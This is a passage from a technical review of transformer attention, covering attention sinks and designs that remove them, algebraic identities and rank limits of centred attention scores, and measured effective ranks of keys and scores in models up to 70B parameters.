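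A simpler account is that sinks let a head have little effect when it isn't needed. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector is the shortest in the text they examined, so attending to it changes the output very little. Such a head would have a high sink score on most texts despite having a specific function. *Transient Reserves* reports a similar pattern in three GPT-2 induction heads, which are dormant on ordinary text and give 79% to 97% of their attention to the first token. A rising sink rate therefore doesn't mean that other kinds of specialised head are disappearing.

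### Training length and input length

To test their second prediction, Barbero and colleagues trained 120M-parameter models on contexts of different lengths, using 5 billion tokens for each model. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time had almost no sinks. Sinks were much more common in models trained on longer contexts, up to a plateau. The models had similar prediction losses.

Gu and colleagues found that the measured sink rate tends to fall as the input gets longer, especially at strict thresholds. The two results are compatible because training on longer contexts can make a model attend more strongly to the first token, while a longer input only divides each token's attention among more positions.

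Suppose a head always gives the first token a score 5.53 higher than the score shared by all the other tokens. The attention weight from the last token to the first would then be as follows.

| Input length | Weight on the first token | Multiple of an even share |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 80% | 51 |
| 1,024 | 20% | 202 |
| 131,072 | 0.19% | 252 |

The difference in scores would have to grow from 5.5 to 13.2 to keep the first token's weight at 80% with 131,072 tokens. Real scores aren't equal, so this doesn't predict what happens in Llama 3.1 70B, but it does show that a sink rate measured on 64 tokens can't be assumed to hold at 128K, even if the difference in scores stays the same.

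In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained models of about a million parameters on sequences of 96 tokens and tested them on up to 768. The average share of attention on the first token fell from 31.6% to 12.6%, but rose from about 30 to 97 times what it would be if attention were spread evenly. They conclude that the sink gets worse with length. In the table above, however, this multiple rises from 51 to 202 with no change in the head's preference, so a rising multiple isn't enough to show that a sink has strengthened.

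It is unclear how much the context length used in training affects sinks. In Sun and colleagues' 7B models, sink rates were nearly the same at maximum training lengths of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens (42.1%, 46.3% and 46.0%). Perhaps longer contexts mainly make sinks develop sooner. The 7B models saw 100 billion training tokens, twenty times as many as the 120M models, so even those trained on short contexts had time to develop sinks. This explanation is a guess, because the two studies also differ in model size and in the shortest length they tried.

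Sun and colleagues did find a large effect when they ignored errors at early positions during training. Models that learned only from predictions with at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of context had sink rates between 1.2% and 13.0%. They infer that sinks mainly help heads make short-range predictions by ignoring distant text. But they measured the rate on 64-token texts, and they had never trained these models on predictions at such early positions. The models may have had sinks further into a text, beyond the 64 tokens measured.

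Rizwan and colleagues saw a similar drop, from 31.6% to 4.9% of attention, when they trained their small model to predict only the final answer to a question instead of every token. In that experiment too, most of the positions measured were not directly part of the training objective. Measuring sinks beyond position 2,048 in Sun and colleagues' models would show whether long-context training removes them.

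### A short key that points the right way

The score between a query and a key depends on the lengths of both vectors and on the angle between them. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, the key of the first token, which is the sink, is much shorter than the average of the others but points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

For example, suppose a head of dimension 128 has a query of length 16, and every key except the first has length 16 and is at right angles to the query, so it scores 0. If the first key has length 8 but is at 60 degrees to the query, it scores 16 × 8 × 0.5 / √128, or about 5.7. In a text of 64 tokens, the first token then gets 82% of the attention, even though its key is half as long as the others. A study that looked only at key lengths, such as one using key incoherence (the largest squared key length divided by the average), would miss this sink.

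The first token's key can be so consistent because of massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of a token's internal vector. Sun and colleagues traced them through Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. One or two early MLPs create the large values, which persist until late layers cancel them. Before each attention step, the model rescales the token's vector to a standard size, which shrinks all but the few huge entries to almost nothing. The rescaled vector, and therefore the key, is nearly the same whatever the first token was. Heads can learn to produce queries that match this key.

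In all seven models that Sun and colleagues checked, more than 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. The first token attends only to itself, so the attention layers always process it the same way, which pushes its vector in the direction that the early MLPs amplify.

Sinks can also form without massive activations. When Sun and colleagues replaced the rescaling step with a function that treats each entry separately, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, but the sink rate rose from 46.0% to 61.0%. Measuring activations would therefore be a poor substitute for measuring attention.

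### Designs that remove the sink

Softmax weights must sum to one, so a head has to attend to some position even when none is useful. Gu and colleagues tested this explanation in models with a billion parameters by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each position a weight between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The sink rate fell from 45.1% to 2.5%, while the prediction loss rose only slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In a smaller model, sinks returned when they made the sigmoid weights sum to one.

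Gated attention keeps softmax but multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the current token's vector, so a head can reduce its output to almost nothing. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a model that activates 2.5 billion of its 15 billion parameters at a time. Gating reduced the average share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%.

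| Model | Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1M (Rizwan and colleagues) | Gate | Average attention | 31.6% | 26.1% |
| 60M (Gu and colleagues) | Learned key with zero value | Sink rate | 18.2% | 0.0% |
| 1B (Gu and colleagues) | Sigmoid instead of softmax | Sink rate | 45.1% | 2.5% |
| 7B (Sun and colleagues) | Gate | Sink rate | 46.0% | 4.5% |
| 15B (Qiu and colleagues) | Gate | Average attention | 46.7% | 4.8% |

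The table's rows use two measures, so only the changes within each row are comparable. To reduce attention to the first token, the gate has to respond to the current token and differ between heads. When Qiu and colleagues made all heads share one set of gates, 30.1% of attention still went to the first token, and when the gates ignored the input, 36.4% did. Training also has to bring the gate's values down. The average value was 0.116 in the 15B model but 0.686 in the model that Rizwan and colleagues trained briefly, which may be why the gate had so little effect in that model. Rizwan and colleagues' three runs without a gate ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, so the small drop in the table could be due to chance.

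These results fit the idea that sinks limit mixing, because a gate also limits it, but they don't fit Barbero and colleagues' stronger claim that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts well. Qiu and colleagues trained two 1.7B models, one with gates and one without, on texts of up to 32K tokens. On RULER, a test of retrieval and reasoning over long texts, both scored about 80 at 32K. After the researchers extended the position encoding to 128K, the gated model scored 58.8 at that length and the ungated one 31.7.

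A third design computes the softmax as if there were one more token, with a learned score b and no content. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is also a kind of gate. Each ordinary weight is multiplied by Z / (Z + e^b), where Z is the sum of e^score over the real tokens. In the earlier example, "the cat sat", Z is 11.1. If e^b is 100, all three weights shrink to a tenth, so "cat" gets 0.067 instead of 0.665. The head passes on much less, but the ranking of the tokens is the same.

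According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), the open models gpt-oss and MiMo-V2-Flash use a learned term of this type. Such a term tends to move the sink rather than remove it. In Gu and colleagues' 60M model, 73% of heads had a sink on the learned key and none had one on the first token. However, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned term absorbed most of the sink in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others. The developers left the term out of their final design.

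The sink rate at 70B therefore depends on the model. On short texts, nearly three quarters of Llama 3.1 70B's heads have strong sinks, while a gated model of the same size might have almost none. The largest model with a measured rate in these studies is Llama 3.1 405B. *Kimi K3*, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of about a million tokens, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers. The other 69 use a form of linear attention, which summarises earlier text in a fixed-size memory, so the usual sink rate doesn't apply to them. Rizwan and colleagues note that Kimi K3's technical report gives benchmark scores but no sink measurements.

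## What the algebra of attention fixes at every size

Unlike the sink rate, some properties of attention are the same in every model because they follow from how a head computes its scores. Lee calls these "mechanism-level" invariants and distinguishes them from "model-level" regularities, which appeared in every model tested but do not follow from that computation.

### The sixteen models in Lee's survey

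The survey covers seven model families.

| Family | Parameters | Key-value heads | Grouped-query attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160M, 410M, 1B, 2.8B | 1,680 | No |
| GPT-2 | 124M, 355M, 774M | 1,248 | No |
| OPT | 350M, 1.3B | 1,152 | No |
| Phi-2 | 2.7B | 1,024 | No |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B, 3B | 352 | Yes |
| Mistral | 7B | 256 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | 176 | Yes |
| All | 16 models | 5,888 | |

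Lee ran each model on excerpts of about 3,000 words from *A Tale of Two Cities*, *On the Origin of Species*, *Hamlet*, the King James Bible and *The Wealth of Nations*. Testing 16 models on five texts at five context lengths, from 64 to 1,024 tokens, gave 400 measurements.

The survey provides less evidence about size than that number suggests, because only one of the models has more than 3 billion parameters. Most of the pooled data also comes from older designs. The three families that use grouped-query attention, as Llama 3 70B does, contribute 784 heads, or 13% of the total. The texts are all famous English books that the models had probably seen in training, so results that agree across these books may not hold for code or unfamiliar documents.

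### Subtracting the mean of each row

Lee's main object is the row-centred score matrix. If S(i, j) is the score between the query at position i and the key at position j, in a text of L tokens, its entries are

S(i, j) − (1/L) Σ S(i, m),

where the sum runs over all L positions m. A causal model uses only the scores for positions up to i, so Lee also defines a causal version, which subtracts the mean of those i scores.

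Suppose a head has dimension 1. For the tokens "the cat sat", its queries are −1, 2 and 1, and its keys are 1, 2 and 0. The scores for "sat" are then 1, 2 and 0, as in the earlier example.

| Query | Scores | Minus the mean of all scores | Minus the mean of visible scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −1, −2, 0 | 0, −1, 1 | 0 |
| cat | 2, 4, 0 | 0, 2, −2 | −1, 1 |
| sat | 1, 2, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 0, 1, −1 |

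Centring does not change the attention weights, because it keeps the differences within each row. For "cat", the two ways of centring give different numbers, but both leave the score of "cat" 2 higher than that of "the", so the weights are the same. In *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention*, Sui, Zhang and Tang (2026) also prove the converse: two tables of scores give the same weights only if they differ by a constant in each row.

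This property belongs to ordinary softmax. gpt-oss adds a learned sink score, and *Heads of Security* (2026) points out that shifting only the token scores then moves attention between the tokens and the sink. Shifting the sink score by the same amount cancels the effect. In the example, with a sink score of 0, "sat" gives "cat" 0.610 of its attention before centring and 0.534 after. Centring subtracted the mean, 1, from the token scores, and subtracting 1 from the sink score as well restores 0.610.

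Each row of centred scores sums to zero because its mean has been subtracted. This hardly restricts what a head can do, although Lee describes it as a zero-sum competition among visible positions. In one head of Llama 3.2 1B, the first token's centred score averages about 6.1. To balance that, the other scores need to average only −0.006 in a row of 1,024 tokens, and only −0.00005 in a row of 131,072 tokens.

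Almost half the entries in the full matrix are scores for tokens that come after the query, and the causal mask hides them. These scores never affect the model's predictions, so training does not directly shape them. A statistic computed on the full matrix therefore mixes the pattern in the scores that the model uses with the pattern in the masked scores.

### The rank of the scores

The rank of a matrix is the number of its components with a nonzero singular value. To see why head dimension limits the rank, note that subtracting a row's mean score has the same effect as subtracting the average key from every key:

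q · k_j − average of (q · k_m) = q · (k_j − average key).

In the example, the average key is 1, so the centred keys are 0, 1 and −1. Multiplying them by each query gives the third column of the table above. Every centred score is still a dot product of two vectors with d_h entries, divided by √d_h, so the matrix of scores has rank at most d_h. All three rows in the example are multiples of (0, 1, −1), so the rank is 1.

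Lee gives a looser limit of d_h + 1 by counting the subtracted means as one extra component. The tighter limit follows from writing centring as multiplication by the projection matrix I − 11ᵀ/L, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of ones, because multiplying by a matrix cannot raise the rank. The projection removes the direction in which all positions have equal values, so the rank also can't exceed L − 1, and the entries of every column pattern sum to zero. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same projection to study fine-tuning, and shows that applying it leaves the softmax weights unchanged, even with a causal mask.

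For a head of dimension 128, the limits are as follows.

| Context length | Highest possible rank | Share of context length |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63 | 98% |
| 1,024 | 128 | 12.5% |
| 32,768 | 128 | 0.39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.098% |

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes Llama 3.1 70B as a standard transformer, so these limits apply to all its heads. Rotary position encoding doesn't change them, because a rotated query or key still has 128 entries. At the full context length of 128K tokens, one head's 17 billion scores are computed from the 34 million entries in its queries and keys. Finding that these scores use a thousandth of the available dimensions would only recover the head dimension, since 128 is about a thousandth of 128K. Only measurement can show whether a trained head uses far fewer than 128 dimensions.

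The limit doesn't apply to the causal version. With zeros in place of the hidden scores, the example's rows are (0, 0, 0), (−1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, −1), which have rank 2 although the head has dimension 1. The rank can reach L − 1, which is 131,071 at a context length of 128K. Lee found that the causal version needs more components than the full one to explain the same share of variance, and attributes this to the different row means. But changing the row means can add only one to the rank, so the rest of the increase must come from replacing the hidden scores with zeros.

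### The bridge identity

Lee also reads the causal matrix row by row as one list, leaving out the first row, whose only entry is zero. The autocovariance of this list at lag τ is the sum of the products of all pairs of entries τ places apart, divided by the length of the list. Lee's "bridge identity" is that the autocovariances at all lags, including zero, add up to half the autocovariance at lag zero.

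In the example, the list is −1, 1, 0, 1, −1. Before division by the length, the sums are 4, −2, 1, −2 and 1 at lags 0 to 4. They add up to 2, which is half of 4. This must happen because the list sums to zero, and so does its square:

0 = (sum of squares) + 2 × (sum of products of all distinct pairs).

The products of distinct pairs therefore add up to minus half the sum of squares. This argument works for any numbers once their mean is subtracted, whether they come from attention, temperatures or share prices, and statisticians have known the result for years. *A note on the sum of the sample autocorrelation function* (Hassani, 2010) states it in terms of autocorrelations, which are the autocovariances divided by the value at lag zero. The autocorrelations always sum to −1/2 over all lags from one upwards.

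*The sample autocorrelation function and the detection of long-memory processes* (Hassani, Leonenko and Patterson, 2012) concludes that researchers cannot use this sum to tell whether distant values in a series are related, because the sum is the same at every sample size.

Lee's check of the identity gave a ratio of 1.000000 in all 400 measurements. This shows that the code is correct, but random scores would have given the same ratio, so the result is no evidence that structure learned by a small model persists in a large one.

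However, Lee misinterprets the identity, attributing half of the list's total energy (its sum of squares) to correlations within rows and half to correlations between rows. The products of all pairs from two different rows add up to the product of the two row sums, which is zero. In the example, pairs within rows, including each entry paired with itself, contribute 2, and pairs from different rows contribute 0. The identity therefore gives no information about how different queries are related.

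### Why the rank limit does not carry over to attention weights

Softmax can turn scores of rank 1 into weights of full rank. Without the causal mask, the example head would produce these weights:

| Query | the | cat | sat |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.665 |
| cat | 0.117 | 0.867 | 0.016 |
| sat | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |

The centred scores for "cat" are twice those for "sat", but doubling a score squares e^score instead of doubling it, so the rows of weights are no longer multiples of one another. No row is a linear combination of the other two, which makes the rank 3.

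The causal mask raises the rank of the attention weights even when the scores contain no information. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (Li and Yao, 2026) considers a head whose scores are all zero. Without a mask, every token spreads its attention evenly over the whole text, so all rows are the same and the rank is 1. With a mask, the first token attends only to itself, the second splits its attention between two tokens, the third among three, and so on, which gives the weights full rank. *RankFormer* (2026), a paper on time-series models, proves that causal attention weights always have full rank, because every token has a positive weight on itself and none on later tokens. At 131,072 tokens, a head in Llama 3.1 70B therefore has scores of rank at most 128 but weights of rank 131,072, in exact arithmetic.

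Full rank means only that no component is exactly zero. The stable rank is more informative. It is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For Li and Yao's head with zero scores, that sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/L, or about 12.4 at 131,072 tokens. The largest squared singular value lies between 1 and 4, so the stable rank is between about 3 and 12. A few components account for most of the sum, although all 131,072 are nonzero.

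Attention weights computed from low-rank scores can be far from every low-rank matrix, as a counterexample by Sui and colleagues shows. The score from token i to token j is 2sij − sj², with s positive, so the score matrix has rank at most 2. Subtracting si² from every score in row i leaves the weights unchanged and turns the scores into −s(i − j)², so attention falls steeply with distance. If s is large enough, each token attends almost entirely to itself, and no matrix of less than full rank comes close to the weights. The scores in this construction grow with the square of the text's length, so a real head is unlikely to reproduce it at 128K tokens.

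*On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (2021) shows that a head dimension proportional to the logarithm of the sequence length L is enough to approximate sparse causal patterns, in which each token attends to only a few others. A small head dimension therefore doesn't rule out sharp, varied attention over a long text.

The algebra does rule out some patterns. Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models*, prove that a head whose dimension is smaller than the number of tokens can't produce every possible set of weights. In their example, a head of dimension 1 processes two tokens, and the second token's vector is zero. That token's query is then zero whatever the trained matrices are, so it must divide its attention equally and can't split it 75 to 25. They proposed making the head dimension as large as the sequence length, which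 would mean 131,072 instead of 128 for a model like Llama 3.1 70B. The restriction can matter in practice. In *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025), transformers could not learn a regression task from examples unless the head dimension was nearly as large as the dimension of the inputs.

Even a close approximation of the attention scores can give noticeably different weights after softmax. In a companion paper, Lee tested this on five small models at 256 tokens, keeping only the 20 strongest components of the scores, which held 96% to 99% of the variance. The resulting weights differed from the originals by a median total of 0.18 to 0.29 per row, so about 9% to 15% of the attention had moved to different tokens. In the worst rows, 26% to 42% had moved.

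Sui and colleagues directly approximated the attention weights in blocks of 128 queries by 128 keys from GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B. A matrix of rank 5 or 6 was typically enough to keep the total error in every row within 0.25. They left out heads that attend mainly to nearby tokens, and the construction above suggests that those heads may need a higher rank. Algebra does not guarantee such low ranks, so the rank needed could change with model size or context length.

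### Identities and regularities

Researchers can test whether a property is an algebraic identity by replacing the trained weights with random numbers and checking that the property still holds exactly. A property that holds only roughly may not be an identity. Lee found that key incoherence, which compares the longest key with the average, is about 1.5 even in untrained models, although the algebra allows one key to be far longer than the rest. In the table, "trained regularity" therefore means that trained models have the property, whether or not training created it.

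| Property | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Centring the scores leaves the weights unchanged | Algebraic identity | Ordinary softmax depends only on differences between scores |
| Centred scores in each row sum to zero | Algebraic identity | Subtracting the mean from any list has this effect |
| The row-centred score matrix has rank at most d_h | Algebraic identity | Each score is a dot product of two vectors with d_h entries |
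| The autocovariances sum to half the value at lag zero | Algebraic identity | This holds for any list that sums to zero |
| Causal attention weights have full rank | Algebraic identity | Every token gives itself a positive weight |
| A few components hold most of the variance in the scores | Trained regularity | Lee's measurements reach 7B and 1,024 tokens |
| Key incoherence stays near 1.5 | Trained regularity | Lee's measurements reach 7B and 1,024 tokens |
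| Score patterns spread over many positions | Trained regularity | Lee's proof relies on measured properties of the keys |
| Some heads have one identifiable pattern | Trained regularity | Ablations support this at 70B on short texts |
| Many heads attend mainly to the first token | Trained regularity | Measurements reach 405B on 64 tokens, but the share varies with design and training |

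## How many dimensions the attention scores use

A head of dimension 128 can't produce scores of rank above 128, but a trained head may use far fewer dimensions. In small models reading 256 tokens, about ten components hold 90% of the variance in the scores. The direct evidence from 70B models is for keys rather than scores, and the number is much higher, about 80. The two numbers are compatible, but neither shows how many dimensions the scores of a 70B model use at 128K tokens.

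### What effective rank measures

The effective rank is the number of components needed to reach a given share of the variance, so it depends on the share chosen. If the singular values are 3, 1, 1 and 1, their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1. The first component holds 75% of the total, the first two hold 83% and the first three hold 92%, so the effective rank is 3 at a 90% threshold and 1 at a 70% threshold. The stable rank, which divides the sum of the squares by the largest square, is 1.33. Results from different studies are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

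Researchers apply these measures to four objects that are easy to confuse.

| Object | What it depends on | Highest possible rank for a head of dimension 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key weight product | The trained weights | 128 |
| Keys pooled over a corpus | The weights and many texts | 128 |
| Scores on one text | The weights and that text | 128 |
| Attention weights on one text | The scores, the causal mask and softmax | The context length |

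A head's weight product is M = W_Qᵀ W_K, where W_Q and W_K are its query and key matrices. The score between tokens with vectors x and y is xᵀMy / √d_h. The spectrum of M describes which interactions the head could produce, and the spectrum of the scores describes which of them occur in a particular text.

### Scores and weights in five small models

Lee's companion paper measured both spectra in five models, using 256 tokens at a time from the same five books as the survey. The table gives the number of components the median head needs.

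| Model | Head dimension | Scores, 90% | Scores, 99% | Weight product, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | 64 | 2 | 18 | 49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 64 | 8 | 23 | 38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128 | 11 | 39 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 128 | 11 | 40 | 70 |
| Mistral 7B | 128 | 10 | 38 | 66 |

According to the paper's abstract, the results cover 5,888 heads, but that is the total for the sixteen models in the survey. The five models listed here have 2,928 query heads.

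Lee concludes that the scores are low-dimensional because of the text, not the weights. The weights make nearly every direction available, but a given text uses only a few. The results broadly support this. The weight product needs about five times as many components as the scores in Llama 3.2 1B, six to seven times as many in the three larger models, and about 25 times as many in GPT-2.

Lee also exaggerates in describing the spectrum of the weight product as flat in every model. If all components were equally strong, reaching 90% would take 58 of 64 components, or 116 of 128. With random weights, it would take somewhat fewer, because chance makes some components stronger than others. A calculation for matrices with independent random entries gives about 52 components for GPT-2's dimensions, 55 for Llama 3.2 1B's and 109 for Mistral 7B's. GPT-2's actual count of 49 is close to the random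 figure. The counts for Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, 38 and 66, are well below theirs, so training has concentrated their weights too, though much less than the text concentrates the scores.

The comparison has another weakness in the four models that use rotary position encoding, because Lee applied the rotation when computing the scores but not when computing the weight product, M. The rotation changes the product whenever two tokens are at different positions, so the measured M is exact only for the score between a token and itself.

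The scores of the three models with a head dimension of 128 need 10 to 11 components, while those of the two models with a head dimension of 64 need only 2 and 8. This difference counts against Lee's view that head dimension doesn't affect the effective rank of the scores, which is based on the close agreement among the first three. Within the Llama family, the number rises from 8 to 11 as the model grows from 1B to 3B and the head dimension doubles. A 70B Llama model also has a head dimension of 128, so the 3B model and Mistral 7B are better guides to it than the models with a head dimension of 64. The number doesn't rise from the 3B model to Mistral 7B, but both are at least ten times smaller than a 70B model.

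Ten components are also not enough to reproduce what a head does. When Lee kept only the ten strongest components of the scores, 16% to 23% of the attention in a typical row moved to different tokens. With 40 components, 3% to 7% moved. A 70B model could match the small models at the 90% threshold and still differ in the weaker components, which affect where the attention goes.

### Keys in models of up to 70 billion parameters

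In *Loki*, Singhania, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured keys directly at 70B. They ran eleven models, including Llama 2 at 7B, 13B and 70B and Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, on three collections of English text. For each head, they pooled the keys from a whole collection and applied principal component analysis, which subtracts the average key and finds the perpendicular directions in which the keys vary most. They then counted the directions needed to account for 90% of the variance.

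In models with a head dimension of 128, keys used around 80 dimensions on average across all heads and layers. This result was stable across the three collections, and a layer-by-layer analysis of Llama 3 70B showed that keys used well under 128 dimensions in every layer. The rounded average is too coarse to show a small difference between 8B and 70B models, but it rules out the possibility that keys at 70B fill all their dimensions or use only a handful.

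The number of dimensions varies considerably around the average. Early layers tend to need fewer than later ones, and in the two models examined head by head, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, most layers contain a few heads that need many more than the median. Rotary encoding raises the number in most models. Queries in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B are also low-dimensional, while values use nearly every dimension.

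Singhania and colleagues also tested whether a model could rank tokens using only some of these directions. At each step, their method computes rough scores from the strongest directions, keeps the best-scoring tokens, then computes exact scores for those tokens with all 128 dimensions. The table shows the average result on six standard tests when the method keeps a quarter of the tokens. For each model, the table uses directions computed from keys before or after rotation, whichever worked better with 32 directions.

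| Model | Full attention | 64 directions | 32 directions | 16 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.7 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.7 | 60.1 | 58.6 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.3 | 54.7 | 45.6 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.8 | 68.6 | 60.3 | 47.2 |

With 32 directions, the Llama 2 models lost 8% to 9% of their original score at both sizes. Llama 3 8B lost 24% and Llama 3 70B lost 16%. The 70B models held up at least as well as the smaller ones, and the model family mattered more than the size. Some of the loss comes from discarding three quarters of the tokens, which would lower scores even if the ranking were perfect, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of using fewer directions. The tests also use short prompts.

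These results count against Lee's argument that a fixed projection can't exploit the low dimension of the scores because the important directions change with every text. The researchers fixed the directions in advance using a separate collection of text, and the choice of collection made little difference. They chose tokens in Llama 2 7B with 32 fixed directions and again with all 128, and about 90% of all the tokens chosen were in both sets. Lee may still be right that the weights alone don't reveal a useful projection, but the researchers found one using a sample of ordinary text.

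### Why 10 and 80 can both be right

Pooling texts raises the dimension. Suppose the keys in each of eight texts use ten directions, and no two texts share a direction. The pooled keys would then use 80 directions. Real texts share some directions, so the effect is weaker, but the keys from thousands of passages will still use more directions than the keys from one passage of 256 tokens.

A direction contributes to the scores only if both the keys and the queries vary along it. In the simplest case, where the main directions of the queries and keys coincide, the strength of each score component is proportional to the product of the key and query variances. In the following invented example, a head's queries and keys have the same variances.

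| Direction | Key variance | Query variance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

It takes three directions to capture 90% of the key variance, but only two to capture 94% of the variance in the scores. The gap can be far larger when there are 128 directions, many of them weak.

A small sample also makes the spectrum look more concentrated than it is. If a head of dimension 128 had random queries and keys with no preferred direction, its scores would need about 70 components at 256 tokens, about 99 at 1,024 and about 115 at 131,072, because a larger set of random vectors covers the 128 dimensions more evenly. Lee's 10 to 11 components should therefore be compared with 70, not 128, but they are still far fewer than chance would produce.

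It is unclear how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Fixed directions work well, which suggests that different texts share many of the directions that matter for ranking. If so, the queries may account for more of the gap than the pooling does. Measuring the keys and the scores of the same head on the same text would show how much each contributes.

The figure of 80 for a 70B model shows that its keys behave much as they do in smaller models, but it does not estimate the effective rank of the scores. If the queries also behave as they do in smaller models, the scores on a short text probably also need far fewer than 80 components, but this is inferred rather than measured.

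### What happens as the text gets longer

Lee's survey reports that the 20 strongest components hold 98% of the variance in the scores at 256 tokens and 96% at both 512 and 1,024. Lee attributes the fall to the richer structure of longer texts, but the sampling effect described above would also lower the share, even if longer texts were no richer. The companion paper says that the remaining share doesn't grow with length, but in the survey's figures it doubles from 2% to 4% between 256 and 512 tokens.

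We can infer little from these figures about the share at 128K tokens, seven doublings beyond 1,024. If the share has levelled off, it will still be 96%. If it falls by one percentage point per doubling, the average rate between 256 and 1,024 tokens, it will be 89%. The lowest mathematically possible share is 16%, which 20 of the 128 components would hold if all were equal.

There are two reasons to expect the effective rank to rise. A context of 128K tokens can contain a whole book or dozens of unrelated documents, so it begins to resemble the pooled corpora in which keys used about 80 dimensions. Rotary encoding also spreads keys out more over a long text. A pair of entries that rotates a tenth of a turn over 1,024 tokens rotates almost 13 turns over 131,072. Within that pair, keys that point in nearly one direction on the short text will point in every direction on the long one, so they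 will occupy two dimensions instead of one.

Lee also proves an upper bound on how much the attention weights change when only the strongest components are kept, and says that this bound tightens in proportion to 1/√L as the context length L grows. But the bound also contains the sum of the discarded singular values. If individual scores stay about the same size, these singular values grow in proportion to L, because the score table has L × L entries. Together, the two effects would loosen the bound as L grows, unless the score patterns also became more evenly spread. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that a low-rank approximation keeps working at 128K.

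Work on compressing the key-value cache provides indirect evidence about longer texts. *OjaKV* (2025) stores keys and values in fewer dimensions and updates the directions it keeps as the text goes on. On tasks of a few hundred tokens, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B lost very little accuracy when the cache shrank to 0.6 times its original size, and fixed directions also worked very well. Updating the directions helped most clearly on RULER, where the contexts are long and their content changes. This fits the idea that longer texts need more directions in total. However, the method leaves the first and most recent tokens uncompressed, and these make up a larger share of a short text, which may partly explain why short texts did well.

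*LowRAM* (2026) fits low-rank keys to each context separately. At moderate compression, the compressed models perform nearly as well as the originals, including on long contexts, so the keys of a long text must contain some redundancy. But the reconstruction error in the keys and values poorly predicted the model's performance. One likely reason is that a small error in a key can shift attention to the wrong token. A spectrum measured at 128K would have the same limitation, because it measures the size of each component, not its importance to the model.

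*KV-CoRE* (2026) comes closer to a direct measurement. It computes the singular values of keys and values over large datasets, one layer at a time, and compares models and subject areas using a normalised effective rank. It processes the data in pieces, so it can handle long sequences without holding everything in memory. But like the study of Llama 3 70B's keys, it measures a whole dataset, and a head's scores on one long text could have a quite different spectrum.

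### What theory predicts for trained weights

In random-matrix theory, the squared singular values of a single large matrix with independent random entries follow the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which has a continuous bulk with sharp edges. In a trained matrix, a singular value whose square is far above the upper edge is called an outlier, and it is a sign that training has strengthened a particular direction.

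The blog post *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a work in progress, compares the weight products of several models with simulated random ones. Most heads in GPT-2 are close to the random baseline, although a few in the earliest layers have strong outliers. The weight products are more concentrated in larger models, most clearly across the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. This agrees with the comparison above, in which GPT-2 needed almost as many components as random weights and Mistral 7B needed far fewer. If the trend continued to 70B, the weight product there would be more concentrated than in any model Lee tested. The results don't support a similar trend in the scores, which needed more components in the larger models than in GPT-2.

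Boncoraglio, Erba and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions*, derive the spectrum that training should produce. In their model, a single head learns to imitate a target attention pattern from noisy examples. The learned matrix has the same spectrum as one built in three steps:

1. Take the target matrix and add random noise, which shrinks as the number of examples grows.
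2. Subtract a fixed amount from every eigenvalue. The amount depends on weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights.
3. Set any eigenvalue that is now negative to zero, and rescale the rest.

With a threshold of 1, for example, eigenvalues of 3, 1.2 and 0.4 become 2, 0.2 and 0. The learned matrix is low-rank because weak directions vanish. Strong directions stand out from the noise as outliers. With more examples, the head recovers more directions, roughly from strongest to weakest.

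The theory may be compatible with Lee's finding that weights use most of their dimensions, because the two measure rank against different sizes. The theory uses the width of the model, which is the length of each token's vector, while Lee uses the head dimension. In Llama 3 70B these are 8,192 and 128, so a weight product that used all 128 directions equally would still have less than 2% of the rank that a matrix of its size could have. The theory also assumes that the head is wide enough to hold every direction that survives the threshold. A real head may have many more useful directions to learn than it has dimensions, and could then use all of its dimensions.

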